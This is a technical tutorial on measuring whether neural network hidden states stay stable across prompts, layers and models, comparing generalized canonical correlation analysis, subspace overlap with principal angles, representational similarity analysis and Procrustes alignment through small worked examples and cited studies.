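# Measuring whether neural network representations are stable across contexts: generalized canonical correlation analysis, subspace overlap and representational similarity analysis

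## Hidden states, contexts and the meanings of stability

Interpretability research tries to work out what is encoded in a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers into which it turns each input. Representational stability is the degree to which activations keep the same organisation when there is a change in the prompt before the input, the dataset the input comes from, or the layer at which the activations are recorded. Three measures of stability are in common use. Generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) finds patterns over the inputs that recur in several sets of activations. Subspace overlap compares the directions along which the activations vary. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between the activations for different inputs.

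These measures can give quite different results for the same network, so "stable" must be defined before the scores can be interpreted. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, applied all three to language models that had to name an object from its description. They concluded that the relational structure of the concepts persists across contexts. The example here is a simplified version of their task.

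### From text to a matrix

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of d numbers for each token. That vector is the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, d is 4,096; in the 70B version it is 8,192. The vectors pass up through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it:

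$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention output at layer ℓ and $m_\ell$ the feed-forward output. If the hidden state is (1, 0, 2), attention adds (0, 3, 0) and the feed-forward network adds (−1, 0, 1), then the next layer receives (0, 3, 3). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a name that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The sum has a useful consequence, which *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) spells out: the stream keeps the same basis from the bottom of the model to the top. Activation number 17 at layer 21 is activation number 17 at layer 20 plus whatever layer 21 added.

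Suppose a researcher has 1,000 short descriptions, such as "dried grape" or "Earth's natural satellite". The researcher puts prompt A, which contains a few example pairs of descriptions and words, before each description and runs the model once per description. The researcher then repeats this with prompt B, which contains different example pairs. Each run yields one hidden state at a given layer, such as layer 20, taken at the last token because the model predicts its answer from that position. The descriptions are the items and the prompts are the contexts.

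Stacking the hidden states as rows gives one matrix per context, $X^A$ and $X^B$, each with n = 1,000 rows and d = 4,096 columns. Row i belongs to the same description in both matrices, so the items are paired. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, build the same kind of matrix pair from images or texts that a model reads under two instructions, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?".

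Each row of such a matrix is a point in feature space, which has one axis per activation. Each column holds one activation's values across all items, so it is a point in sample space, which has one axis per item. Subspace overlap works in feature space and canonical correlation works in sample space, which explains most of the differences between the two methods.

### The linear algebra, on four items

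Four made-up hidden states with three activations each are enough to show the operations. Suppose that prompt A produces these:

| Item | Hidden state | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| raisin | (22, 21, 6) | (2, 11, 1) |
| crepe | (30, 15, 4) | (10, 5, −1) |
| ukulele | (10, 5, 4) | (−10, −5, −1) |
| moon | (18, −1, 6) | (−2, −11, 1) |

Centring subtracts each column's mean from that column. The mean hidden state here is (20, 10, 5), and the right-hand column shows the centred values. Researchers centre each context separately, which removes any shift that a prompt adds equally to every item. If prompt B only added 100 to the first activation of all four words, the two centred matrices would be identical. Researchers usually want this, but a stability score can then be perfect even when the shift makes a classifier with a fixed threshold stop working.

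In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how the hidden states of about 1,000 words moved when they replaced a neutral template ("Thinking of the following concept") with templates about perception, feelings and similar topics. Based on their dispersion figures, the individual movements pointed roughly 38 to 50 degrees away from the average movement, compared with about 90 degrees if they had been spread evenly over all directions. Centring would therefore remove a shift common to the words but leave considerable word-specific movement.

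Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the centred matrix as $X = U \Sigma V^\top$. It breaks the matrix into a few pieces, each made of a direction in feature space (a column of V), a pattern over the items (a column of U) and a strength (a singular value, on the diagonal of Σ). For the four words:

| Direction in feature space | Singular value | Pattern over raisin, crepe, ukulele, moon |
|---|---|---|
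| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 20 | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 10 | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

We get raisin's row back by multiplying each direction by its singular value and by raisin's entry in the pattern, then adding the results: 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (−0.8, 0.6, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 11, 1).

The directions are the principal components. Each one's share of the variance is proportional to its squared singular value. The squared values here are 400, 100 and 4, so the shares are about 79%, 20% and 1%. The first component separates the two foods from the two other things. Xu and colleagues kept enough components to reach 95% of the variance, which would be two here. This choice assumes that large variance marks important structure, and Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, calls that assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. (The tutorial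 mostly stores items as columns, so its matrices are transposed relative to the ones here.) With 1,000 items, at most 999 components can have any variance, however large d is.

A subspace is the set of all points reachable by adding multiples of some chosen directions. The first two components span a plane in the three-dimensional feature space. They form an orthonormal basis for that plane because each has length 1 (0.6² + 0.8² = 1) and they are perpendicular (their dot product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0). The plane has infinitely many other orthonormal bases, including (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Subspace overlap compares the planes, so its value does not depend on which bases are chosen.

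Projection finds the point in a subspace closest to a given vector. Raisin's dot products with the two components are 10 and 5, so its projection onto the plane is (2, 11, 0), and the leftover (0, 0, 1) is perpendicular to the plane. A linear probe is a simple classifier that also uses projection: it takes the dot product of a hidden state with one fixed direction and compares the result with a threshold. For a "food" probe that uses the first component as its direction, the dot products for the four words are 10, 10, −10 and −10, so a threshold of zero classifies them correctly.

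### Three things that can stay the same

Suppose that prompt B gives every centred hidden state a quarter turn in the plane of the first two activations, so that (a, b, c) becomes (−b, a, c). Raisin moves from (2, 11, 1) to (−11, 2, 1). The turn leaves every distance between items unchanged, so raisin is still about 10 from crepe and 20 from ukulele. In this sense the representation is perfectly stable. RSA measures this kind of stability by correlating the tables of distances from the two prompts.

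The old food probe no longer works, though. It now outputs −5, 5, −5 and 5, and no threshold separates raisin and crepe from the rest. The direction that carries most of the variance has turned by 90 degrees. Subspace overlap measures whether the representation uses the same directions in feature space, and here the result depends on how many components the researcher keeps. The overlap is 0 with one component per context and 1 with two, because the turn stays within the plane. A high overlap therefore means that the variance occupies the same region of feature space, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular probe in that region still works.

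A new probe along (−0.8, 0.6, 0) again outputs 10, 10, −10 and −10, so refitting the probe recovers the same linear information. Canonical correlation and its many-context version, GCCA, measure how much linear information the contexts share in this sense. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) makes the link exact for two contexts. If we assign every item a random target number and fit the best linear readout of those numbers in each context, the agreement between the two sets of predictions, averaged over random targets and suitably normalised, equals the mean squared canonical correlation.

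Conversely, the distances between words can change while a probe keeps working. If a prompt C stretches the second principal component of prompt A's hidden states tenfold, raisin is 100 away from crepe but still only 20 from ukulele. Its nearest neighbour has changed, and RSA (as a rank correlation of Euclidean distances) drops from 1 to 0.5. Yet the original food probe works as before, and the plane of the first two components is the same. The linear information is also the same, because dividing by ten undoes the stretch. The food distinction would be lost to every linear probe only if a prompt reduced the first component to zero.

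In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of several dozen measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) leave the researcher to decide which of these changes should count as instability. The researcher first states which transformations leave a representation equivalent, then picks a measure that ignores exactly those. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) tie the decision to whatever reads the representation. Two representations that differ for a rigid reader, such as a frozen probe, may be identical for a more flexible one, such as a probe refitted in every context.

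### What each measure needs

RSA compares the distance between items i and j in one context with the distance between them in another, so i and j must be the same items in both. GCCA also needs the same items in every context, because it correlates values item by item. To check that a correlation is real, Xu and colleagues shuffle the rows of each matrix independently, which breaks the pairing of items across matrices but preserves the variances and covariances within each one. Neither method needs the contexts to share coordinates, because RSA uses only the distances between items and GCCA fits separate weights for each context.

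Subspace overlap, by contrast, requires the same activations in both contexts. It takes dot products between a direction from one context and a direction from the other, so activation 17 must be the same activation in both. The items can be entirely different, and one context can have more of them than the other, because principal components depend only on the activations' variances and covariances, which stay the same when the items are reordered.

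| What stays the same | Measure | Paired items | Shared coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between items | RSA | needed | not needed |
| Directions in feature space | Subspace overlap | not needed | needed |
| Recoverable linear information | GCCA | needed | not needed |

All three measures can be used to compare two prompts placed before the same descriptions, at the same layer of the same model, because the items are paired and the hidden states share common axes. They can also be used to compare two layers of one model, because every item passes through every layer and the layers share the axes of the residual stream.

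Representations are harder to compare when the contexts are different datasets. If one context is the 1,000 descriptions and the other is 1,000 arithmetic problems, row 1 of the first matrix has no counterpart in the second, so subspace overlap is the only one of the three methods that can be used. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between four-dimensional subspaces fitted on different domains in a model with d = 5,120. The medicine and finance subspaces overlapped by 0.51 for persona and 0.82 for writing style, whereas two random subspaces of that size would overlap by less than 0.001 on average. Researchers can sometimes create paired rows, for example by translating every description into French, and can then use RSA and GCCA as well.

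Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained separately, and their hidden states differ in size, with 4,096 and 3,584 activations respectively. Overlap between their subspaces is therefore undefined, but RSA and GCCA can still compare the two models' hidden states for the same descriptions.

GCCA also requires more items than activations, but the running example has only 1,000 items and 4,096 activations. Some linear combination of the activations will therefore fit almost any pattern over the items, so two unrelated contexts can reach canonical correlations of 1. Researchers avoid this by first reducing each matrix to fewer components or by penalising large weights.

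### Reusing probes and steering directions

Stability matters in practice because people fit a direction in one context and use it in another. They train a probe on one dataset and use it to monitor other text. Or they extract a steering vector, a direction they add to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour, and apply it to other tasks. This can go badly wrong. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a direction for factuality can reverse as a conversation proceeds.

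However, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) warns that when a probe fails to transfer, this does not establish that the information has disappeared. In one of the paper's experiments, frozen probes on random networks scored 20.6 to 28.9% on fresh numbered text but only 11.1 to 12.2% when the numbering was removed. Removing the numbering also shortened the input and moved every token. The probe may have been reading the wrong direction, as in the quarter turn above.

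A change of direction does not always matter either. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to fine-tuned successors. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but on the main test set the probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by no more than 0.027. The size of the rotation helps explain this, since even directions 35 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.82.

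The link between geometry and use looks even weaker for steering. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors fitted on different datasets. In Gemma-3 12B, one vector transfers to other datasets even though it doesn't align with the vectors fitted on them. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors align moderately, but steering has no effect.

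## Generalized canonical correlation analysis step by step

When a prompt rotates the hidden states, a frozen probe can fail even though a refitted one recovers the same values. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), introduced by Harold Hotelling in 1936, measures how much refitting can recover. It picks one linear readout in each of two contexts so that their readings correlate as strongly as possible across the items. Generalized CCA (GCCA) does the same for three or more contexts.

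### Two contexts

A weight vector $w_A$ with d entries turns each hidden state into one number. Multiplying a centred matrix by it gives $X^A w_A$, a list of n readings, one per item. The first canonical correlation between prompt A and a new prompt D is the highest correlation that any two weight vectors can achieve:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w_A,\,w_D} \operatorname{corr}(X^A w_A,\; X^D w_D)$$

The next pair of weight vectors maximises the correlation again, but its readings must be uncorrelated with the earlier readings in both contexts. This continues until there are as many pairs as dimensions in the context with fewer dimensions.

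The SVD gives all the correlations at once. It factors $X^A$ as $U_A \Sigma_A V_A^\top$, where the columns of $U_A$ are orthonormal patterns over the items. Every possible list of readings from prompt A is a linear combination of these patterns. Since $w_A$ can scale each pattern freely, the singular values in $\Sigma_A$ don't affect the correlations. The canonical correlations are the singular values of $U_A^\top U_D$, the matrix of dot products between the two contexts' patterns.

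The correlation of two centred lists is the cosine of the angle between them in sample space, and each context's patterns span a subspace of that space. The first canonical correlation is therefore the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces, and the later ones are the cosines of the remaining principal angles. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, trace this geometric interpretation back to Hotelling's paper.

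We can work through the calculation with the four words from earlier. Suppose we keep the two strongest components of prompt A, whose patterns over raisin, crepe, ukulele and moon are (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The first pattern separates food from non-food. Suppose prompt D also has two components, one with the same food pattern and one with the pattern (0.7, −0.7, −0.1, 0.1). The food patterns have a dot product of 1, the other two have a dot product of 0.6, and the cross terms are zero, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6. These correspond to angles of 0 and 53 degrees.

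The strengths of the components did not affect this result. If prompt D expressed the food distinction at a hundredth of the size, the first canonical correlation would still be 1. Canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear map of either context's activations. This makes CCA suitable for testing whether linear information is preserved when the context changes, but it also means that a weak pattern counts as much as a dominant one.

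### Turning the correlations into one score

Researchers usually report a single number, such as the mean canonical correlation, which is 0.8 for prompts A and D, or the mean squared canonical correlation, which is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. The mean squared correlation is the average share of variance in one context's patterns that a linear regression on the other context can predict. It has the same formula as subspace overlap, but in sample space instead of feature space.

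Both averages give every component equal weight. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argue that a plain mean typically underestimates similarity, because networks don't rely on all the dimensions of a layer. They compared layers of image and text networks during training with the same layers at the end of training. Many canonical correlations kept changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled early stayed stable, while the 100 least settled ones drifted, which suggests these were mostly noise.

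Two methods from that period try to deal with this. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) truncates each matrix to its top principal components and then takes the mean canonical correlation. PWCCA (projection weighted CCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed, takes a weighted mean. Each canonical pattern's weight is proportional to the sum of its absolute dot products with the columns of one context's data matrix. In prompt A, those sums are 12 + 16 = 28 for the food pattern and 8 + 6 = 14 for the other pattern, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the PWCCA similarity is 0.87 instead of 0.8. Weights computed from prompt D could give a different answer, so the measure is not symmetric.

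The choice of summary can matter a lot. *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) compared networks that encode microscope images of tissue. For one group of encoders on small image patches, average similarity was 0.56 to 0.62 with SVCCA and 0.77 to 0.84 with PWCCA. On whole slides, the SVCCA and PWCCA scores were only weakly correlated across pairs of encoders (0.118). That correlation is uncertain because it comes from only six encoders and few slides relative to the number of activations. Still, an SVCCA score from one study is not comparable with a PWCCA score from another.

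Truncating first is still common. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) compares a vision-language model's hidden states for the same words with no image, a blank or noisy image, or a real one. It standardises every activation, keeps ten principal components per context, computes a separate canonical correlation for each component, and averages each correlation over variants of the prompt. A change in the hidden states outside the ten retained components would not show up in these correlations.

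### Five ways to go beyond two contexts

GCCA fits one readout per context and uses it in every comparison. Running CCA on each pair of contexts and averaging the results would give each pair its own weights. With three prompts, for example, the readout of prompt A that correlates best with prompt B may be unrelated to the one that correlates best with prompt C.

The readouts of K contexts have a K × K correlation matrix, Φ, with ones on the diagonal. Ideally every other entry would be 1 too. When that is impossible, which matrix is best depends on the criterion chosen. In 1971 the statistician Jon Kettenring catalogued five criteria, two of them his own.

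For two contexts, all five criteria lead to ordinary CCA. The matrix then has a single free entry, ρ, and its eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. Each criterion improves as ρ rises, so they all select the same weights.

Three contexts have three correlations, and raising one may lower another. Suppose that one choice of weights makes all three correlations 0.5, while another makes two contexts agree perfectly and leaves the third unrelated to both:

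| Criterion | Goal | All three correlations 0.5 | One correlation 1, two 0 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMCOR | largest sum of entries | 6 | 5 | partial agreement among all |
| MAXVAR | largest top eigenvalue | 2 | 2 | tie |
| SSQCOR | largest sum of squared entries | 4.5 | 5 | the perfect pair |
| MINVAR | smallest bottom eigenvalue | 0.5 | 0 | the perfect pair |
| GENVAR | smallest determinant | 0.5 | 0 | the perfect pair |

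SUMCOR seems the best fit for a stability study because it rewards broad agreement. However, *Graph Multiview Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2018) describes it as NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. MAXVAR can be solved exactly with standard linear algebra, and *Learning Representations of Social Media Users* (2018) uses it for that reason. *Stimulus-Informed Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis for Group Analysis of Neural Responses* (2024) presents MAXVAR as a relaxation of SUMCOR, meaning an easier problem solved in its place. The rest of this section is about MAXVAR.

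### Deriving MAXVAR

MAXVAR looks for a set of consensus patterns that every context can reproduce as well as possible. The patterns form the columns of a matrix G, which has n rows and r columns. Row i gives the consensus coordinates of item i, and G belongs to no particular context. Each context c has its own weight matrix $W_c$, with d rows and r columns, which turns its hidden states into an approximation of G. The problem is

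$$\min_{G,\,W_1,\dots,W_K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \lVert G - X_c W_c \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad G^\top G = I$$

where the squared norm is the sum of all squared entries. The constraint rules out the useless solution in which G and all the weights are zero, and it also keeps the consensus patterns uncorrelated with one another.

Start by holding G fixed. Finding $W_c$ is then an ordinary least-squares regression of G on the hidden states of context c. If no activation is redundant, the solution is

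$$W_c = (X_c^\top X_c)^{-1} X_c^\top G$$

and the fitted values are $X_c W_c = P_c G$, where $P_c = U_c U_c^\top$. This $P_c$ is an n × n projector. It takes any pattern over the items and returns the closest pattern that a linear readout of context c can produce.

The squared error left in context c is $r - \operatorname{tr}(G^\top P_c G)$. Adding up the contexts gives

$$Kr - \operatorname{tr}(G^\top M G), \qquad M = \sum_{c=1}^{K} P_c$$

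So minimising the error means maximising the trace. Since the columns of G must be orthonormal, the trace is largest when they are the r eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. The procedure is to form a projector for each context, add the projectors, take the leading eigenvectors of the sum as G, and compute each $W_c$ by regression.

$W_c$ holds readout weights, which can be quite different from the directions along which the shared information varies. Suppose a consensus pattern contrasts raisin with ukulele and is proportional to (1, 0, −1, 0). Prompt A's three activations reproduce it exactly with the weights (0.03, 0.04, 0.5). Those weights point almost entirely along the third activation, which holds about 1% of prompt A's variance. The weight there has to be large because the signal is so small. This difference matters whenever a study compares the weights themselves, as Xu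 and colleagues do when they measure overlap between the projection matrices that GCCA fits to a model's layers.

### Reading the eigenvalues

The eigenvalue of a consensus pattern g equals $\sum_c g^\top P_c g$, where each term is the R² of a regression of g on one context. With K contexts, the eigenvalue therefore lies between 0 and K, and it reaches K only if every regression fits g perfectly.

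For two contexts, each canonical correlation ρ produces an eigenvalue of 1 + ρ for the normalised sum of the two matched patterns and 1 − ρ for their normalised difference. Prompts A and D have correlations of 1 and 0.6, so their eigenvalues are 2, 1.6, 0.4 and 0. The value 1.6 is 80% of the maximum, although the correlation is only 0.6. Even two unrelated patterns give an eigenvalue of 1, or half the maximum, because the consensus combines both patterns and so correlates with each. Rescaling the eigenvalue λ to (λ − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of contexts, removes this offset and turns 1.6 into 0.6.

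A harder problem appears with three contexts, and one-dimensional contexts are enough to show it. Suppose each prompt yields one pattern over the four words, and each pattern contrasts raisin with a different word:

| Prompt | Raisin | Crepe | Ukulele | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |

Every pair of patterns has a correlation of 0.5. M has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the correlation matrix: 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The leading consensus pattern contrasts raisin with the other words. Each of the three prompts explains two thirds of its variance, and these shares add up to the leading eigenvalue, 2.

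Now suppose that prompts 1 and 2 have identical patterns and prompt 3 has an unrelated one. The eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0. The leading consensus pattern is the one that prompts 1 and 2 share, so the R² values are 1, 1 and 0, which again sum to 2. Partial agreement among all three contexts and full agreement between only two can therefore give the same top eigenvalue, and the rescaled score is 0.5 in both examples.

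The remaining eigenvalues differ here, but they help little in practice because contexts with dozens of dimensions produce many eigenvalues, and it is unclear which of the smaller ones belong with which of the larger ones. It is better to report every context's R² for each consensus pattern. An eigenvalue above K − 1 does guarantee that every context contributes, since no R² exceeds 1. With three contexts, an eigenvalue of 2.5 implies an R² of at least 0.5 in each.

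### Ridge terms, truncation and the choice of rank

The derivation fails when there are more activations than items, as in the running example. The projectors are then typically all the same, so M has 999 eigenvalues equal to K, whatever the hidden states contain.

One remedy is a ridge term, a penalty on large weights. It adds $\kappa \lVert W_c \rVert_F^2$ to the error of each context and changes the projector to

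$$P_c^{\kappa} = X_c (X_c^\top X_c + \kappa I)^{-1} X_c^\top$$

The rest of the derivation is unchanged. The new matrix is no longer a projector, because it shrinks patterns instead of keeping or dropping them. It multiplies a component with singular value σ by σ²/(σ² + κ). With κ = 100, the three components of prompt A, whose squared singular values are 400, 100 and 4, get factors of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.04.

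The ridge makes the method sensitive to variance, which it otherwise ignores. For the earlier contrast between raisin and ukulele, prompt A reproduces the target readings (1, 0, −1, 0) exactly without a ridge. With κ = 100, the readings become about (0.42, 0.38, −0.42, −0.38), which is nearly the food pattern, because the ridge penalizes the large weights needed to read the low-variance part of the contrast.

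The eigenvalues also shrink. Three identical copies of prompt A would have a top eigenvalue of 2.4 instead of 3, so a study needs to report κ alongside its eigenvalues. If one context's activations are half as large as the others', the same κ penalises that context more heavily and reduces its contribution, even if it carries the same information. Setting κ in proportion to each context's total variance avoids this.

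The other common remedy is to reduce each context to its top principal components before GCCA. This truncation multiplies each component by 1 or 0, whereas the ridge shrinks components gradually. Keeping two components of prompt A retains the food pattern in full but discards the third component, even if every other context shares it.

Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026), in *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, offer some evidence that variance is a poor guide to which dimensions to keep. They reduced an image encoder's representations from 768 to 384 dimensions, using either CCA with a second encoder or PCA, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset, was 73.1% with CCA and 68.4% with PCA, compared with 68.6% for the original representations.

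However, some of that gain may not come from selection. In another experiment, CCA kept all 192 of the smallest encoder's dimensions and still raised accuracy from 34.2% to almost 45%. When CCA keeps every dimension, it is an invertible linear map, which can't add linear information. Accuracy probably rose because CCA also whitens the representations, giving every direction equal variance, which makes the classifier easier to train. CCA was also less accurate than PCA (76.3% versus 78.1%) when it reduced the largest encoder's representations from 1,024 dimensions to 192.

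The researcher must also choose r, the number of consensus patterns. The row shuffle that Xu and colleagues use to check their correlations can supply a rule:

1. Shuffle the items separately in each context.
2. Rerun GCCA with the same truncation and the same κ, and record the largest eigenvalue.
3. Repeat this many times, say 1,000, to build a permutation null.
4. Keep the real components whose eigenvalues exceed the 95th percentile of that null.

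The rule assumes that the items are interchangeable. If the dataset contains five paraphrases of each description, the rows are not independent, so the researcher should shuffle whole groups of paraphrases.

Passing the test is also evidence only that some contexts share something, and two agreeing contexts out of ten could be enough to pass. Shuffling one context at a time is more informative because it tests what that context contributes. In the example with three correlations of 0.5, shuffling prompt 3 alone would lower the top eigenvalue from 2 to about 1.5, ignoring chance correlations. In the example with the identical pair, the eigenvalue would stay at 2 because prompt 3 contributed nothing to it.

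### When the shared subspace is real

GCCA always returns a consensus, so it is worth asking when that consensus is something the contexts truly have in common. The mathematical results assume that each data matrix is a sum of two parts:

$$X_c = G S_c^\top + C_c H_c^\top$$

In this noise-free model, G holds D patterns common to every context, $C_c$ holds patterns private to context c, and $S_c$ and $H_c$ describe how the activations mix them.

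According to a theorem by Ibrahim and Sidiropoulos, which Karakasis and Saad cite, CCA on two contexts recovers exactly the subspace that G spans if the common patterns and both sets of private patterns are linearly independent and neither context's mixing collapses any of them. The patterns may be correlated, as long as none is a linear combination of the others. A private pattern that appears in both contexts would violate linear independence, because it would be indistinguishable from a common one.

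Additional contexts make recovery easier. A result by Sørensen and colleagues allows some contexts to share private patterns, provided that no such pattern appears in all of them. It requires the number of items to be at least

$$D + \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{c} L_c$$

where $L_c$ is the number of private patterns in context c. Karakasis and Saad work through a case with 1,000 items, 10 common patterns and 800 private patterns per context. Five contexts would need 1,010 items, so recovery is impossible. Six contexts need only 970.

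These theorems concern the exact intersection of the contexts' subspaces, and MAXVAR doesn't always find it. In experiments by Sørensen and colleagues, MAXVAR failed when the data matrices were approximately low rank, whereas an algorithm that fixed the rank of each matrix in advance succeeded. MAXVAR fails in this case because an unregularised projector weights all of a context's components equally, even if 50 are strong and 500 are faint and noisy. Hidden states often have a spectrum of this kind, which is a good reason to truncate or add a ridge term despite the drawbacks.

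Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, extend the theory to contexts that distort the common factors nonlinearly. They prove that combining three or more contexts isolates the jointly correlated subspace and removes private variation. Their main theory assumes Gaussian factors and smooth, invertible distortions, and it uses nonlinear readouts, so it doesn't prove the same result for linear GCCA on language-model activations.

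GCCA's assumption of a single common subspace is sometimes wrong. For example, ten prompts might fall into two families, each with its own shared structure. *Subspace Clustering of Subspaces* (Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 2025) sorts the data matrices into groups and estimates one shared subspace per group, with GCCA as the special case of a single group. This method would handle the ambiguous example above well, because it could put the identical pair in one group and the unrelated context in another.

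Even perfect recovery of the common patterns doesn't show what they represent. If the same 1,000 descriptions follow every prompt, their lengths are also the same in every context. A pattern that only tracks description length could therefore reach an eigenvalue close to K, and identifiability theorems don't distinguish such a pattern from a more interesting one.

### A rigid alternative: generalized Procrustes analysis

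Much of GCCA's power comes from letting each context stretch its activations freely. Generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA) allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises

$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} \lVert X_c \Omega_c - G \rVert_F^2$$

where every $\Omega_c$ is an orthogonal matrix, so distances and angles between items stay exactly as they were. The algorithm alternates between two steps: it averages the rotated contexts to update G, then finds the rotation that brings each context closest to the new average. In the earlier examples, GPA could undo prompt B's quarter turn completely, but not prompt C's tenfold stretch. GCCA could undo both.

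*Multi-way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on separately trained models, treating each model as a context. Its version of GCCA truncates each matrix by SVD and has no ridge term. Unlike the derivation above, it takes the smallest eigenvalues of a block matrix, but these equal K − λ, so it finds the same consensus subspace as MAXVAR.

Their main test used TED talk transcripts in up to ten languages, with a different encoder for each language. They fitted the alignment on training sentences, then checked for each test sentence whether the nearest sentence in another language was its translation. The table shows the fraction of correct matches for each method, including the paper's own, GCPA, which starts from GPA and trains a small network to bring matched items closer together.

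| Languages aligned | GPA | GCCA | GCPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.572 | 0.628 | 0.637 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.531 | 0.553 |
| 10 | 0.433 | 0.487 | 0.503 |

GCCA scores about 0.05 higher than GPA throughout. The test sentences were not used in fitting, so this result is better evidence of shared linear structure than a high eigenvalue on the fitted items would be. The gap also suggests that rotations alone miss some of what the encoders have in common.

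This advantage does not hold for every task. Achara and colleagues also clustered short user requests by intent, using ten multilingual models. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect clustering and about 0 for a random one, was 0.198 without alignment, 0.198 with GPA and 0.194 with GCCA. In a test on images, text and audio, the average cosine distance between matched items was slightly larger with GCCA (0.744) than with GPA (0.729).

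GCCA also depends more than GPA on correct pairing. When the researchers shuffled 75% of the training sentences in three languages, GCCA's accuracy fell further than GPA's. In a separate test on images, text and audio, they corrupted half of the pairings in five of the ten sets of representations, but GCCA stayed slightly ahead (0.219 against 0.199).

The paper claims that GCCA's distortions harm model stitching, in which a classifier trained on one model's representations is applied to another's. This is plausible, but the paper's stitching experiments don't include GCCA, so only the geometric argument supports the claim.

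Chanda and Madiraju aligned tissue-image encoders in a shared 64-dimensional space and searched 5,000 candidates for each patch's counterpart from another encoder. MAXVAR GCCA ranked the right patch first 99.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Procrustes alignment. The trade-off was that Procrustes preserved the original neighbourhoods best, with an overlap of 0.744 between each patch's nearest neighbours before and after alignment.

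In the same study, the GCCA space predicted some cancer mutations better than the best single encoder did, raising the AUC for one gene from about 0.55 to 0.63. But it was worse at predicting mutations in another gene, TP53, in two of the cancers tested. The study's explanation is that predicting mutations relies more on signals specific to individual encoders, which GCCA isn't designed to preserve.

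## Principal angles and subspace overlap

Subspace overlap compares directions directly, so it is better evidence than a GCCA score of whether a probe or steering vector from one context will be useful in another. GCCA fits new weights for every context, so its score can be high even when the original vector no longer points in a useful direction.

### Defining and computing the angles

Two lines through the origin form a single angle, but larger subspaces need several. Suppose that subspace 𝒰 has k dimensions and subspace 𝒱 has m, with k no larger than m. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in 𝒰 and any vector in 𝒱:

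$$\cos\theta_1 = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U},\; v \in \mathcal{V}} u^\top v, \qquad \lVert u \rVert = \lVert v \rVert = 1$$

Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the vectors that achieve this maximum. The second angle comes from the same maximisation, except that u must be perpendicular to $u_1$ and v to $v_1$. Each later step excludes all the directions used so far, and the procedure ends after k steps, when the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. The first angle is zero if the two subspaces share a line, and the first two are zero if they share a plane. *Estimation of Local Geometric Structure on Manifolds from Noisy Data* (2025) traces the idea to Camille Jordan in 1875.

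Nobody has to search through all those vectors. The standard algorithm comes from Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*:

1. Find an orthonormal basis for each subspace and store the two bases as the columns of U (d × k) and V (d × m).
2. Multiply them to get the k × m matrix $U^\top V$.
3. Take the singular values of that matrix. They are the cosines of the principal angles.

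This works because every unit vector in 𝒰 has the form Uy for some unit vector y, and every unit vector in 𝒱 has the form Vz. The dot product to maximise is therefore $y^\top (U^\top V) z$, and its maximum is the largest singular value of $U^\top V$. The perpendicularity conditions on u and v become the same conditions on y and z, which produce the remaining singular values in turn. (Canonical correlations come out of the same calculation on bases in sample space.)

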